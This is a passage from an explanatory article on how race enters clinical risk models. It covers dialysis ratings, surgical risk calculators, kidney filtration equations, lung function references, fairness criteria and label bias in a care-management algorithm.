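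Errors in the birth calculator could also go unnoticed. Its predictions concern women who attempt a vaginal birth, so a hospital checking them would normally leave out everyone who had a planned cesarean. In the example, that would exclude all 100 Black women, and the hospital could not find out if their true chance of success had been 75%, the same as the White women's. A doctor who expects an attempt to fail may also turn to surgery sooner, and Foley and colleagues call for research on whether bias affects how long clinicians wait.

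### BiDil and the claim that a drug works differently by race

In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration approved BiDil, a combination of two older drugs, to treat heart failure in patients who identify as Black. The evidence was a randomized trial, published in 2004, in which the combination reduced deaths among self-identified Black patients. BiDil failed commercially, and Vyas and colleagues say this failure cast doubt on race-based medicine but did not end it.

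Because the trial was randomized, it measured the drug's causal effect in the people enrolled. Let Δ(*r*) be the risk of death without the drug minus the risk with it, among patients of race *r*. The trial showed that Δ(Black) is above zero, which is good reason for a Black patient with heart failure to consider the drug. The label's restriction to one race also suggests that Δ is smaller or zero for everyone else, but the trial could not test that because it enrolled only Black patients.

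Showing a difference would have required patients of several races in both arms of the trial. Even then, the result could depend on how researchers measured the benefit. Suppose a drug prevents a third of deaths in every group. It saves 4 of every 100 patients in a group where 12 would otherwise die, and 2 of every 100 in a group where 6 would. The relative benefit is the same, but the absolute benefit is twice as large in the first group, even though patients' bodies handle the drug the same way.

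Even if the relative benefit did differ by race, race need not be the reason. Epidemiologists call a variable an effect modifier when a treatment's effect varies across its categories. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology* explains that researchers looking for effect modification should not adjust for the other factors that come with the category, because those factors are part of what they are measuring. For instance, race could modify a drug's effect because Black patients more often had heart failure caused by high blood pressure, or because they differed in what other drugs they took. A doctor who knew those facts about a patient would do better to use them instead of race, since they would also identify the White patients who were likely to benefit and the Black patients who were not.

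## Comparing the performance of hospitals and clinics

Regulators and patients also use risk models to compare hospitals and clinics. A high death rate may mean that a hospital's care is poor, or that its patients were sicker when they arrived. Analysts use risk adjustment to try to tell these apart. They use a model to estimate how many of a provider's patients would have died if each had faced the national average risk for someone with the same recorded characteristics. The provider's score is its actual number of deaths divided by this expected number, so a score above 1 means more deaths than expected.

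### How race changes a clinic's score

Suppose a clinic provides dialysis, which filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. It treats 100 patients for a year, 80 of them Black, and 20 patients die. Nationally, 40% of dialysis patients are Black. Among patients who are otherwise alike, 17% of Black patients and 22% of others die each year, so the overall death rate is 20%.

| Model | Expected deaths | Score |
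|---|---|---|
| Without race | 100 × 20% = 20 | 20 / 20 = 1.00 |
| With race | 80 × 17% + 20 × 22% = 18 | 20 / 18 = 1.11 |

The clinic looks average without race in the model and 11% worse than average with it, although its care and number of deaths do not change. If Black patients had the higher risk, adding race would improve the clinic's score instead.

A difference this small would not change the clinic's official label. CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, calls a dialysis center "worse than expected" only if the whole margin of error around its score is above 1. With 20 deaths, that margin runs from about 0.7 to 1.7. But the score itself also counts toward a star rating that helps patients choose a center, along with measures such as hospital admissions and access to the transplant waiting list (CMS, *Dialysis Facility Quality of Patient Care Star Rating TEP Summary Report*, 2026).

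### Dialysis ratings with and without race

A study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2026 simulated this change for 6,895 American dialysis centers, using data from 2017 to 2020 to rate each center on deaths with and without race and ethnicity in the model. Brown University reports that 27% of the centers with the highest proportions of Black patients moved into a better category when race and ethnicity were removed, as did nearly 22% of the centers with the most socially disadvantaged patients. About 15% of the centers with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse category. Centers serving more disadvantaged patients generally received worse ratings when race was included, and that gap almost disappeared when it was removed.

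Centers with many Black patients gained from a model without race because Black patients live longer on dialysis than other patients. *Grand Challenge*, an article on survival paradoxes, cites an older national comparison that found 187 deaths a year per 1,000 Black patients and 223 per 1,000 White patients, after adjustment for age and other factors. Such a model therefore predicts too many deaths at these centers, and their actual numbers look low by comparison.

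Kalbfleisch, Wolfe and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2010 data on 5,920 centers (*Risk Adjustment and the Assessment of Disparities in Dialysis Mortality Outcomes*). In the tenth of centers with the highest share of Black patients, the score was 0.93 without race and 1.06 with it. The number of deaths was the same in both calculations, so leaving out race must have raised the expected number by about 14%.

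Nobody is sure why Black patients survive longer. Kalbfleisch and colleagues mention genetic differences, better nutrition, and the possibility that Black patients are healthier when they start dialysis. Transplants may also contribute. Younger Black patients with kidney failure are less likely to get one, which could leave more of the healthier patients on dialysis.

### Separating patients from centers

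The race term in Medicare's model is meant to reflect differences between patients, but an ordinary comparison of Black and White patients also picks up differences between the centers that treat them. Suppose race makes no difference to survival, and that 10% of patients die at a good center and 15% at a bad one. Each center treats 1,000 people, and Black patients make up 20% of the good center's patients and 80% of the bad one's. Across both centers, 14% of Black patients and 11% of White patients die, only because of where they are treated. If a model used these two rates to adjust for race, the expected number of deaths at the bad center would be 134. The center's score, its actual deaths divided by its expected deaths, would then be 150/134, or 1.12. It should be 1.20, because 125 deaths would be expected without the race adjustment.

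Kalbfleisch and colleagues avoid this error by fitting the model in two stages. They first compare patients only with others at the same center, which gives the weights for age, race, illnesses and so on. In the example, this comparison would find no racial difference. They then estimate the national average death rate and add up each patient's expected deaths:

*E* = Σ *H*(*t*) × e^(*s*)

Here *s* is the sum of the patient's weights, as in UTICalc, and *H*(*t*) is the average risk that builds up over the time *t* the patient spends at the center. A weight of −0.26 for being Black would multiply a patient's expected deaths by 0.77, which is the ratio of 17% to 22% in the invented clinic.

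With race handled this way, scores rose with a center's share of Black patients, both for Black patients and, more steeply, for non-Black patients. This is the best evidence in the study that something is wrong at centers with larger shares of Black patients or in the areas around them, because survival differences between the races can't explain why non-Black patients do worse there than non-Black patients elsewhere. Patients at these centers also lived in poorer areas, with an average income of about $39,000 against $50,000. Adjusting for the income of a patient's postal area hardly changed the results for race, though area income is a crude measure of one person's circumstances.

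### The end of race collection

Medicare had been getting patients' race from a form that dialysis centers fill in when someone starts treatment for kidney failure. In *Non-Substantive Change Request*, CMS official Parham (2025) asked the White House budget office in May 2025 to approve removing four items from the form. The request cites two executive orders as the reason, one on "gender ideology" and one ending federal diversity programs, and does not discuss the effect on ratings. The change took effect on July 16, 2025 (CMS, 2025).

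The National Kidney Foundation, American Society of Nephrology and American Nephrology Nurses Association objected in their *Request to Reinstate Race and Ethnicity Data Collection*. They point out that the form is how the country knows that Black Americans develop kidney failure at nearly four times the rate of White Americans. This argument about monitoring would hold even if Medicare stopped adjusting its ratings for race. On December 30, 2025, the nurses were still asking for the fields to be restored, in the American Nephrology Nurses Association's *Request to Reinstate Race and Ethnicity Fields on Form CMS-2728* (2025).

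The simulation shows the effect of removing race from the model entirely, but Medicare has not made clear whether it will do that. The manual that CMS proposed in July 2026 for the 2027 ratings still lists race and ethnicity as inputs, along with state death rates broken down by race, so race enters the calculation twice. Besides the form, CMS can draw on enrollment records, insurance claims and transplant data, and it already holds the race of most people who started dialysis before the change. But patients turn over quickly, and about half of those in the 2010 data had been in treatment for less than two years.

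If the other sources are less reliable, the scores will shift even though the model still includes race. Suppose the records list 20 of the invented clinic's 80 Black patients under another race. The model then predicts 19 deaths instead of 18, and the clinic's score improves from 1.11 to 1.05.

### Worse care or different patients?

The usual argument against adjusting for race is that it can excuse bad care. If Black patients die more often because hospitals treat them worse, a race-aware model predicts those deaths, and a hospital that treats its Black patients as badly as the average hospital does will score 1.00. For this reason, the National Quality Forum, which endorses quality measures in the United States, had a standing policy against adjustments that hide disparities.

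Supporters of adjusting for race argue that providers shouldn't be blamed or credited for differences they did not cause. If a hospital's patients arrive sicker in ways that the records miss, the hospital will get a worse score for admitting them if the model omits race. The National Quality Forum accepted a version of this argument in 2011, when it approved the race-adjusted death measure for dialysis despite its policy against such adjustment.

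For dialysis, the first argument applies in reverse. Because Black patients survive longer on dialysis, leaving race out of the model can hide poor care at the centers that treat most of them. Kalli Koukounas Green, who led the simulation, worries that patients will choose a center for its improved rating without knowing that only the model has changed. But a better rating could spare centers in poor areas an undeserved bad reputation if their higher death rates come from their patients' living conditions.

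Which argument is right in a given case depends on where the racial difference arises. The model should adjust for the part that exists before patients reach the provider or is otherwise outside the provider's control, but not for the part that comes from the provider's own care. Separating the two requires a causal claim that a race term can't establish, because its weight combines both parts. Comparing patients within the same center helps, since it keeps the model from attributing a bad center's results to race. It doesn't help if nearly every center treats its Black patients worse than its White ones, because the model then includes that gap in the outcomes it expects for Black patients.

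CMS makes different choices for different outcomes. Its measure of how many new dialysis patients get onto the transplant waiting list adjusts for age and illness but not for race. The agency notes that centers have substantial control over whether patients get listed, since they educate patients and refer them for evaluation. If a center's Black patients rarely reach the list, its score will fall, as it should if the center is failing to refer them. A center has less control over how long its patients live, so there is a better case for adjusting the death measure for race. But if low transplant rates are part of the reason Black patients on dialysis live longer, the difference in survival partly reflects what centers do.

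### The heart surgeons' calculator

Heart surgery models follow the more familiar pattern of estimating a higher risk for Black patients. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons uses its risk models to counsel patients before an operation and to compare surgical programs. Most of these programs let the society publish their results. In late 2020, the chairman of a congressional committee asked the society to reconsider its use of race. He argued that scoring Black patients as higher risk could lead surgeons to treat them less aggressively.

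The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (2020) refused to remove race from its surgical risk models. It reported that its own analysts and a team at Duke University had each tested the models with and without race. Without race, some models substantially underestimated Black patients' risk, even after the analysts added an indicator of low income. The society argued that using such a model would mean knowingly giving Black patients false information before they consented to surgery. It also argued that the model would make programs with many Black patients appear to have more deaths than expected, and that surgeons might then turn Black patients away to protect their reputations.

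The society also rejected Vyas and colleagues' example of a low-risk bypass patient, whose estimated risk of death, about 0.5%, rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point when the user changed the race to Black. It said no surgeon or patient would decide against an operation because of that difference. This is probably true, but it weakens the society's own case about consent, because leaving out such a small difference would hardly mislead this patient either.

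The same difference matters more when comparing programs, because the comparison depends on relative risk, and the patient's relative risk rose by about 19%. If half of a program's patients were Black and each had a risk about 20% higher than a similar White patient's, a model that assigned every patient the risk of a similar White patient would predict about 9% too few deaths. The program's score would rise from 1.00 to 1.10 with no change in its care.

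The society's letter gives no figures for how inaccurate the models were without race, so its claim about consent is hard to assess. It also offers no evidence that surgeons would avoid Black patients. The society said it knew of no one who had been denied surgery because of the race term, but its registry covers only people who had an operation, so it would not reveal patients turned away for either reason. Surgeons also have an interest in the result, since a higher expected number of deaths improves their scores. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, the society still kept race in its calculator as of May 2026. They count it as one of two medical societies that have refused to remove race from a calculator because of the loss of accuracy; the other society's calculator estimates the risk of bone fractures.

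### Whether one model can do both jobs

A patient deciding about surgery wants to know her risk from all causes, including any worse care she is likely to get, while an analyst comparing hospitals wants to know what her risk would have been with good ordinary care. These two risks are the same only if none of the racial difference in risk comes from differences in care.

Suppose that after a certain operation, 2% of White patients die, compared with 3% of Black patients whose records are otherwise the same. Half of the gap comes from illness before surgery that the records miss, and half from hospitals responding more slowly when Black patients develop complications. A typical hospital operates on 200 Black patients, and 6 of them die.

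| Risk used for each Black patient | Expected deaths | Score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (model with race) | 6 | 1.00 | Right for counseling, but excuses the slow response |
| About 2% (model without race, if most patients are White) | 4 | 1.50 | Too low for counseling, and blames the hospital for patients' earlier illness |
| 2.5% (risk with the care White patients get) | 5 | 1.20 | Right for comparing hospitals |

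The society's argument is sound for the first row if the model is used for counseling. Its list of what the race term might stand for includes genes, poverty, behavior and access to care, but not the quality of the surgery or follow-up care. If the race term doesn't reflect differences in quality, the same model can be used for both counseling and comparing hospitals. Otherwise, neither including race nor removing it produces the 2.5% needed to compare hospitals.

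Getting closer to that figure requires better data on patients' condition before the operation. The society said in 2020 that it planned to add a measure of neighborhood deprivation and a better measure of frailty, and to reduce or drop the race term if the data supported it. Models for comparing hospitals could then rely on these measures, while the counseling model kept race as long as it improved the estimates. Ideally, a patient's estimate would also include her own hospital's record, which a model for comparing hospitals has to leave out.

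Hospitals can also look at their results separately by race, as the society planned to let its members do. If a hospital's Black patients do worse than similar White patients there, it has reason to investigate, whatever its overall score. The numbers at a single hospital are often too small to be conclusive. For example, six deaths among 200 patients are compatible with a long-run average of about 2 to 13 deaths per 200 patients, so analysts would need to combine data from several years or hospitals.

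## Measuring kidney and lung function: one number with several uses

The heart surgeons' calculator has two uses, counseling patients and comparing surgical programs. Kidney and lung tests have many more, because nobody designed them for a single decision. A kidney equation estimates how well a patient's kidneys are filtering blood now, and a lung test compares how much air a patient can blow out with the amount expected of a healthy person. Both are diagnostic in Basu's sense because they concern the present. Doctors, transplant programs, pharmacists, employers and insurers apply their own cutoffs to the results. Changing how a formula treats race can therefore affect all these decisions at once, and the same patient may gain from one and lose from another.

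### Estimating filtration from a blood test

Doctors describe kidney function by the filtration rate, the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. They usually report it in milliliters per minute, adjusted to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square meters. To measure it directly, staff give the patient a marker substance and track how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories normally estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. People with more muscle also tend to have more creatinine, so the equations used for the estimate include age and sex to correct roughly for muscle mass.

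The 2009 equation also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. In its developers' data, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other people with the same measured filtration. The usual explanation was greater muscle mass, but the data did not establish the cause, and Horsfall and colleagues call this explanation a conjecture.

The 2021 equation has no race term. For a man whose creatinine *c* is above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, the formula in *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* reduces to

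filtration = 142 × (*c* / 0.9)^(−1.2) × 0.9938^(age)

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, the 2021 equation, which omits race, estimates kidney filtration at 58 mL/min/1.73 m². The 2009 equation gave 62 if he was Black and 54 if he was not. Filtration that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease, so the new equation changes his diagnosis only if he is Black.

The developers of the 2021 equation tested both versions on 4,050 people whose filtration rate had been measured directly. Only 579 of them were Black. The table gives the median error in the units above and the share of estimates within 30% of the measured rate.

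| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high; 85% within 30% | 0.5 too high; 90% within 30% |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low; 86% | 0.5 too high; 90% |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low; 87% | 3.9 too high; 87% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low; 91% | 2.9 too high; 91% |

The multiplier was too large for these Black participants, but leaving it out was worse. Interpolation between the first two rows suggests that a multiplier of about 1.10 would have removed the median error. That figure is uncertain, because the 2009 equation fitted Black participants well once the developers allowed for differences in how the studies had measured filtration.

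Some hospitals had just dropped the multiplier, but the 2021 developers refitted the whole equation without race, which split the error between the two groups. The difference between the groups' median errors grew from 3.2 units to 7.6, although large errors became equally common in both. The old equation is therefore preferable if the goal is equal median errors, and the new one if the goal is equal rates of large errors.

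Adding a second blood test improves accuracy more than either including or omitting race. The test measures cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter. An equation using cystatin C alone, without a race term, had almost no median error in either group, and using both cystatin C and creatinine gave the best results. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, which pooled several tests of such combined equations, found that they overestimated filtration by an average of 1.8 units in both Black and non-Black participants, though the estimate for Black participants was much less certain. Cost is one obstacle to using the second test. At Cook County Health in Chicago, where most patients are Black or Latino, 20% to 30% of patients pay for their own care, according to McGovern's summary of a panel discussion among clinicians.

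*CYSTATIN C* reports that the federation of European laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, but without the value for Black patients, because Black people make up a smaller share of Europe's population. This keeps the estimates accurate for most Europeans, but if the American results apply in Europe, it also gives Black Europeans the largest error in the table.

### Diagnosis and transplant waiting time

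When applied to a national survey, the 2021 creatinine equation raised the estimated share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3%, or about 620,000 more people. It lowered the estimated share among other adults from 11.7% to 10.3%, or about 3.1 million fewer people.

Part of each change is probably error, since the equation gives Black patients estimates that are slightly too low and other patients estimates that are slightly too high. In the developers' test, it put 61.8% of Black participants in the correct stage of kidney function, compared with 63.2% for the old equation. For other participants, the figure fell from 68.5% to 66.7%. These results don't show that the new equation diagnoses Black patients more accurately. For them, it errs toward finding disease early, which helps patients who need treatment but worries some who don't. At Cook County Health, the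 change led to difficult conversations with patients who had just learned that they had kidney disease.

The case for the 2021 equation is stronger for transplants. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney once their estimated filtration falls to 20 or they begin dialysis. Under the old equation, a 60-year-old man reached 20 at a creatinine of about 3.2 if he was not Black and 3.6 if he was. Under the new equation, both men reach 20 at about 3.4. At that level, the old equation still estimated the Black man's filtration at 21.5. If he was losing 3 units of filtration a year, he would have started building up waiting time about six months later under the old equation.

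This is a polar use, because a lower estimate lets a patient start accruing waiting time sooner whether or not it is accurate. Under the GUIDE panel's rules, the effect on disparities should outweigh a few units of error, and the multiplier delayed waiting time for a group with far more kidney failure than others. To address past delays, the transplant network also required transplant centers to backdate the waiting time of Black patients whom the old equation had disadvantaged, according to *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025).

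### Drug doses

The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so pharmacists adjust doses to kidney function. Overestimating kidney function can lead to a toxic dose, and underestimating it can lead to a dose too weak to work, so dosing is a non-polar use. Pharmacists have relied on a different formula, Cockcroft-Gault, for most of these decisions since 1976.

On June 1, 2026, five American pharmacy organizations endorsed replacing the Cockcroft-Gault equation with the 2021 creatinine equation for adults. Their joint statement, published by the National Kidney Foundation (2026), gives several reasons. Cockcroft-Gault's developers used data from 249 White men and guessed at a 15% reduction for women. Pharmacists disagree about which body weight to enter. Laboratories have also changed how they measure creatinine, which lowered the average result by 12%. Because the formula divides by creatinine,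 the same patient now gets an estimate about 14% higher than they would have in the older studies used to set many drug doses. In recent studies, the 2021 equation predicted the clearance of several antibiotics more accurately.

The organizations call the 2021 equation "race-agnostic," but so is Cockcroft-Gault, which uses only creatinine, age, weight and sex. In the National Kidney Foundation's announcement (2026), its chief medical officer said that race-free equations avoid the biases of sorting everyone into two racial categories. That argument applies to the 2009 equation but not to Cockcroft-Gault, so the case for replacing Cockcroft-Gault has to rest on accuracy and consistency.

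Dosing also calls for a different version of the estimate. A drug's clearance depends on the patient's actual filtration, so the pharmacist must undo the adjustment to a standard body size. The 60-year-old man in the example has an estimate of 58 for diagnosis, which is below the cutoff of 60. If his body surface area is 2.1 square meters, his estimate for dosing is 58 × 2.1 / 1.73, or about 70.

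The statement allows exceptions for ongoing trials of drugs with a narrow margin between an effective and a harmful dose, if the trial's rules specify another method. Some pharmacists want more caution, because no one has studied dosing by the new estimate for most drugs that the kidneys clear. Because the equation errs in opposite directions for Black and White patients, a Black patient near a cutoff may miss out on a drug she could safely take, and a White patient may get one that his kidneys can't clear quickly enough. Adding cystatin C would reduce the first risk more than the second.

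### From a breath to a score

In a lung test, the patient takes a full breath and blows into a spirometer, which measures how many liters come out in the first second and in total. The same volume may be healthy for a short woman of 80 but alarming for a tall man of 30, so the laboratory compares the patient's result with the volume a reference equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height.

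A lung function report can give the result as a percentage of the predicted value or as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the predicted value. Doctors usually treat a z-score below −1.645 as abnormal. By definition, about 5% of healthy people score that low.

In a 1990 survey of 181 American and Canadian laboratories, cited by Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 53% did not adjust lung function predictions for ethnicity. Race-specific predictions became recommended practice in 2005. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, published separate predictions for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people. Predictions for African Americans were 10% to 15% lower than those for White people, according to *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*.

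The group's 2022 reference, GLI-Global, gives the same prediction to everyone of the same age, sex and height. It averages the four racial groups, weighting each equally. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that "race neutral" describes how a laboratory picks the reference, since the equation itself is a composite of race-specific equations.

The new reference makes Black patients' results look worse and White patients' look better. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, switching to it raised the rated severity of disease for 22.8% of Black patients and lowered it for 0.3%. Among White patients, the switch lowered the rated severity for 19.3% and raised it for 0.2%.

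### What the average assumes

Whether the new scores are right depends on why Black and White people's average lung volumes differ. If polluted air, hazardous work and poverty have damaged Black people's lungs, a lower prediction makes the damage look normal. If some of the difference has a harmless cause, such as body proportions, a higher prediction makes healthy people look ill.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that every reference takes a position on this question, even one that ignores race. They calculate what share of the gap a reference treats as harm from social and environmental exposures:

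share = (new prediction − old Black prediction) / (old White prediction − old Black prediction)

Keeping the old Black prediction gives a share of 0%, and using the White prediction for everyone gives 100%. Using data on 9,878 American adults, the researchers found that a share of 62% best reproduced GLI-Global's scores for Black adults. An empirical estimate attributes only 26.3% of the gap to social factors. For Asian adults, the best-fitting share was 39%, compared with an empirical estimate of 6.6%.

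A hypothetical Black patient blows out 2.8 liters of air in the first second. For a healthy man of his age and height, the old references predict 3.4 liters if he is Black and 4.0 liters if he is White, with a standard deviation of 13% of each prediction.

| Share of the gap treated as harm | Predicted volume | Percentage of prediction | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (old Black reference) | 3.40 liters | 82% | −1.36 |
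| 26% (empirical estimate) | 3.56 liters | 79% | −1.64 |
| 62% (GLI-Global) | 3.77 liters | 74% | −1.98 |
| 100% (old White reference) | 4.00 liters | 70% | −2.31 |

He is normal under the old Black reference and abnormal under GLI-Global. The empirical estimate puts him almost exactly on the line.

However, the 26% figure is an uncertain target. It comes from an earlier study by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others that used the same national survey and may have missed harms the survey did not record, such as polluted air breathed in childhood. Cooper and Stanojevic (2024), in *Is lung function in a race against time?*, attribute the differences between populations to many exposures over people's lives, which suggests a higher share. Cooper and Stanojevic both helped develop GLI-Global, but its developers chose equal weights to represent the four groups equally, and did not choose 62% because of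 evidence about lungs.

Researchers can't tell which lung function reference is better by checking its predictions in sick people, because it predicts how much air they would blow out if healthy, which nobody can measure. They can test references on healthy volunteers, but the race-neutral GLI-Global will look wrong within each racial group by design. And if some of the "healthy" volunteers have undetected damage, the race-specific reference will look better than it is.

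Another approach is to compare how well each reference's scores predict symptoms and deaths. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show why this can mislead. They invented an absurd reference that predicts the same volume for everyone, whatever their age, sex or height. They tested it among people with a history of smoking or lung trouble. In pairs of one person who died within ten years and one who survived, its scores ranked the person who died lower 79% of the time, compared with 64% for GLI-Global and 60% for the race-specific reference. The absurd reference probably did well because older people blow out less air and die sooner. Its success is not evidence of how a healthy person's lungs should perform.

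### Two things a score cannot do at once

A score satisfies independence if its distribution is the same in every racial group. It satisfies sufficiency if people with the same score have the same chance of each outcome, whatever their race. If outcomes differ between the groups, no score can satisfy both.

Suppose 20% of people with a low lung score die within ten years and 5% of people with a normal score do, whatever their race. That is sufficiency. Suppose also that 30% of each group have low scores, which is independence. Both groups must then have the same death rate, 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%. The general rule is

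P(death | group) = Σ P(death | score) × P(score | group)

If neither term on the right depends on the group, the left side doesn't either. So if one group's death rate is really 12.5%, one condition has to fail. Half of that group could have low scores (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%), which breaks independence. Or 30% could have low scores as before, but at least one of the scores would have to correspond to a higher death rate in that group, which breaks sufficiency.

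Race-specific references aim at independence by comparing each patient with healthy people of the same race, but they fail on sufficiency. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite studies in which Black and White patients who blew out the same volume had the same risk of death, even though the race-specific reference gave the Black patients better scores. Scores from the race-unaware reference, GLI-Global, come close to sufficiency but differ by race on average. Using race in the reference therefore removes information about race from the score.

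For clinical care, sufficiency seems the better choice, because a doctor wants a score to mean the same thing whoever the patient is. The lung societies chose a reference that provides it, though they didn't describe the choice this way in their reports. Hiring is different, because an employer who rejects everyone below a cutoff will turn away the same share of each group if the scores satisfy independence. In 1978, the US workplace safety agency required a race adjustment in its cotton dust rules to stop employers from turning away Black applicants.

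### One patient, four decisions

Suppose the man who blows out 2.8 liters in the first second blows out 3.84 liters in total. The ratio is 0.73, which is normal for his age. In an analysis that Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite, Diao and colleagues (2024) projected how switching to GLI-Global would affect the roughly 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who can complete the test. The table combines the cutoffs and national projections from that analysis.

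| Decision | Old Black reference (82%) | GLI-Global (74%) | Projected change among Black people | Projected change among White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of low lung volume without airway obstruction | Normal | Abnormal | 2.34 million more diagnoses | 5.37 million fewer |
| Firefighter hiring: below 80% fails if the ratio is under 0.75 | Eligible | Ineligible | 754,000 more ineligible | 1.27 million fewer |
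| Workplace impairment: the mildest class starts below 80% | No impairment | Mildest class | 638,000 more rated moderate to severe | 938,000 fewer |
| Lung cancer surgery | More likely to get it | Less likely to get it | No national estimate | No national estimate |

The new diagnosis could lead to further tests and earlier treatment, or to worry and a higher insurance premium. Diao and colleagues could not tell how many of the new findings are real disease. The two references predicted symptoms, hospital stays and deaths about equally well. With a fixed cutoff, however, GLI-Global flagged more Black people who had these outcomes and more who did not, and it flagged fewer White people in both groups.

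The same score disqualifies the man from a job as a firefighter. The national figure overstates how many people would lose work, because it includes everyone exposed to dust or fumes on the job, even if they don't want to be firefighters. The relative change, a near doubling of disqualifications among Black adults, is more informative.

If his work has damaged his lungs, the lower score helps him, because it now counts as an impairment and may bring compensation. Diao and colleagues also projected that disability payments would rise by $1.1 billion a year for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans. But his own military rating would stay at 10%, because his ratio already qualifies him for it.

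A worker seeking compensation therefore wants a low score, while a job applicant wants a high one. In the 1990s, the asbestos manufacturer Owens Corning argued that Black workers in Baltimore could not join a lawsuit over lung damage because they did not meet the race-specific criteria for impairment. A judge rejected the argument in 1999. Had it succeeded, the race adjustment that protected Black applicants in 1978 would have kept these workers out of the lawsuit.

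Most of the workplace changes had not happened by July 2025. Khazanchi and colleagues found that the workplace safety agency, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the national institute for occupational safety still required race-based references in some programs. So did the latest edition of the American Medical Association's guide to rating impairment, which most states use in some form. Its editors had approved a switch to GLI-Global but had not yet published it. The man's lung function could therefore be classified as abnormal at his clinic but normal at a compensation hearing. Khazanchi and colleagues want agencies to encourage workers disadvantaged by the old references to seek new ratings, much as kidney waiting times were backdated. For workers whose payments would fall, they suggest phasing in the change.

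If he has lung cancer, the lower score may lead a surgeon to refuse him an operation that could cure it. Horsfall and colleagues describe a study that gave American surgeons hypothetical cases. Switching to the race-neutral reference cut the share of Black patients they would refer for surgery from 79% to 53%. Fewer operations would mean fewer complications among patients whose lungs are too weak, but also fewer cures. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that race-adjusted references predict complications after surgery no better than race-neutral ones. If so, a surgeon who refuses him at 74% but would have operated at 82% is responding to the choice of reference, since the patient blows out 2.8 liters either way.

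For hiring and compensation, it may be better to ask whether a person can do the work, which a comparison with healthy people measures poorly whichever reference is used. The American agency that pays disability benefits once used the volume of air applicants could blow out in one second to estimate how much oxygen they could use during hard exercise. Khazanchi and colleagues report that these estimates differed from direct measurements by as much as 150%. They also point to a neglected result of the 1974 study of asbestos workers, that Black and White men needed the same breathing capacity to reach a given level of exercise despite the difference in lung volume. A fire department could instead test how well applicants perform the physical tasks of the job, using one standard for everyone, without predicting what their lungs should hold.

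## When the target outcome does not match the purpose

The target outcome, or label, is the recorded quantity that developers train a model to predict. The outcome that matters is often missing from the records, so developers use something close to it, such as the cost of care instead of the need for care. A fire department has the same problem when it rejects applicants for low lung function scores but wants to know whether they can do the job. Label bias arises when the relationship between the recorded outcome and the true one differs between groups. It can affect a model whether or not race is an input.

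### Three kinds of proxy

People use the word "proxy" for three different substitutions in health models, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

| What stands in | What it stands in for | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded outcome | The outcome that matters | Cost of care, for need for care | Change the target |
| Race | Causes of illness that the model does not measure | Donor's race, for variants of the APOL1 gene | Measure the causes |
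| Other variables | Race | Home address, for recorded race | Depends on the purpose; deleting the race field does nothing |

One model can contain all three. For example, a model might use a patient's address to predict spending. The address stands in partly for race, race stands in partly for poverty, and spending stands in for illness. Removing race as an input addresses only the second row of the table. Developers had already left race out of the best-known health algorithm found to have racial bias, which belongs in the first row.

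### The care-management algorithm

Many American health systems run care-management programs that give patients with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These services are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million Americans a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its program if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred patients with scores above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

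The program was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Its inputs included age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and past costs, but not race.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, poorer kidney function and more severe anemia. Unlike the illness count, these four measures don't depend on which illnesses doctors had recorded.

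The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than white patients' care. Less of the money went to surgery and specialists, and more to emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

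To find out how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models, again without race, changing only the outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
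| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

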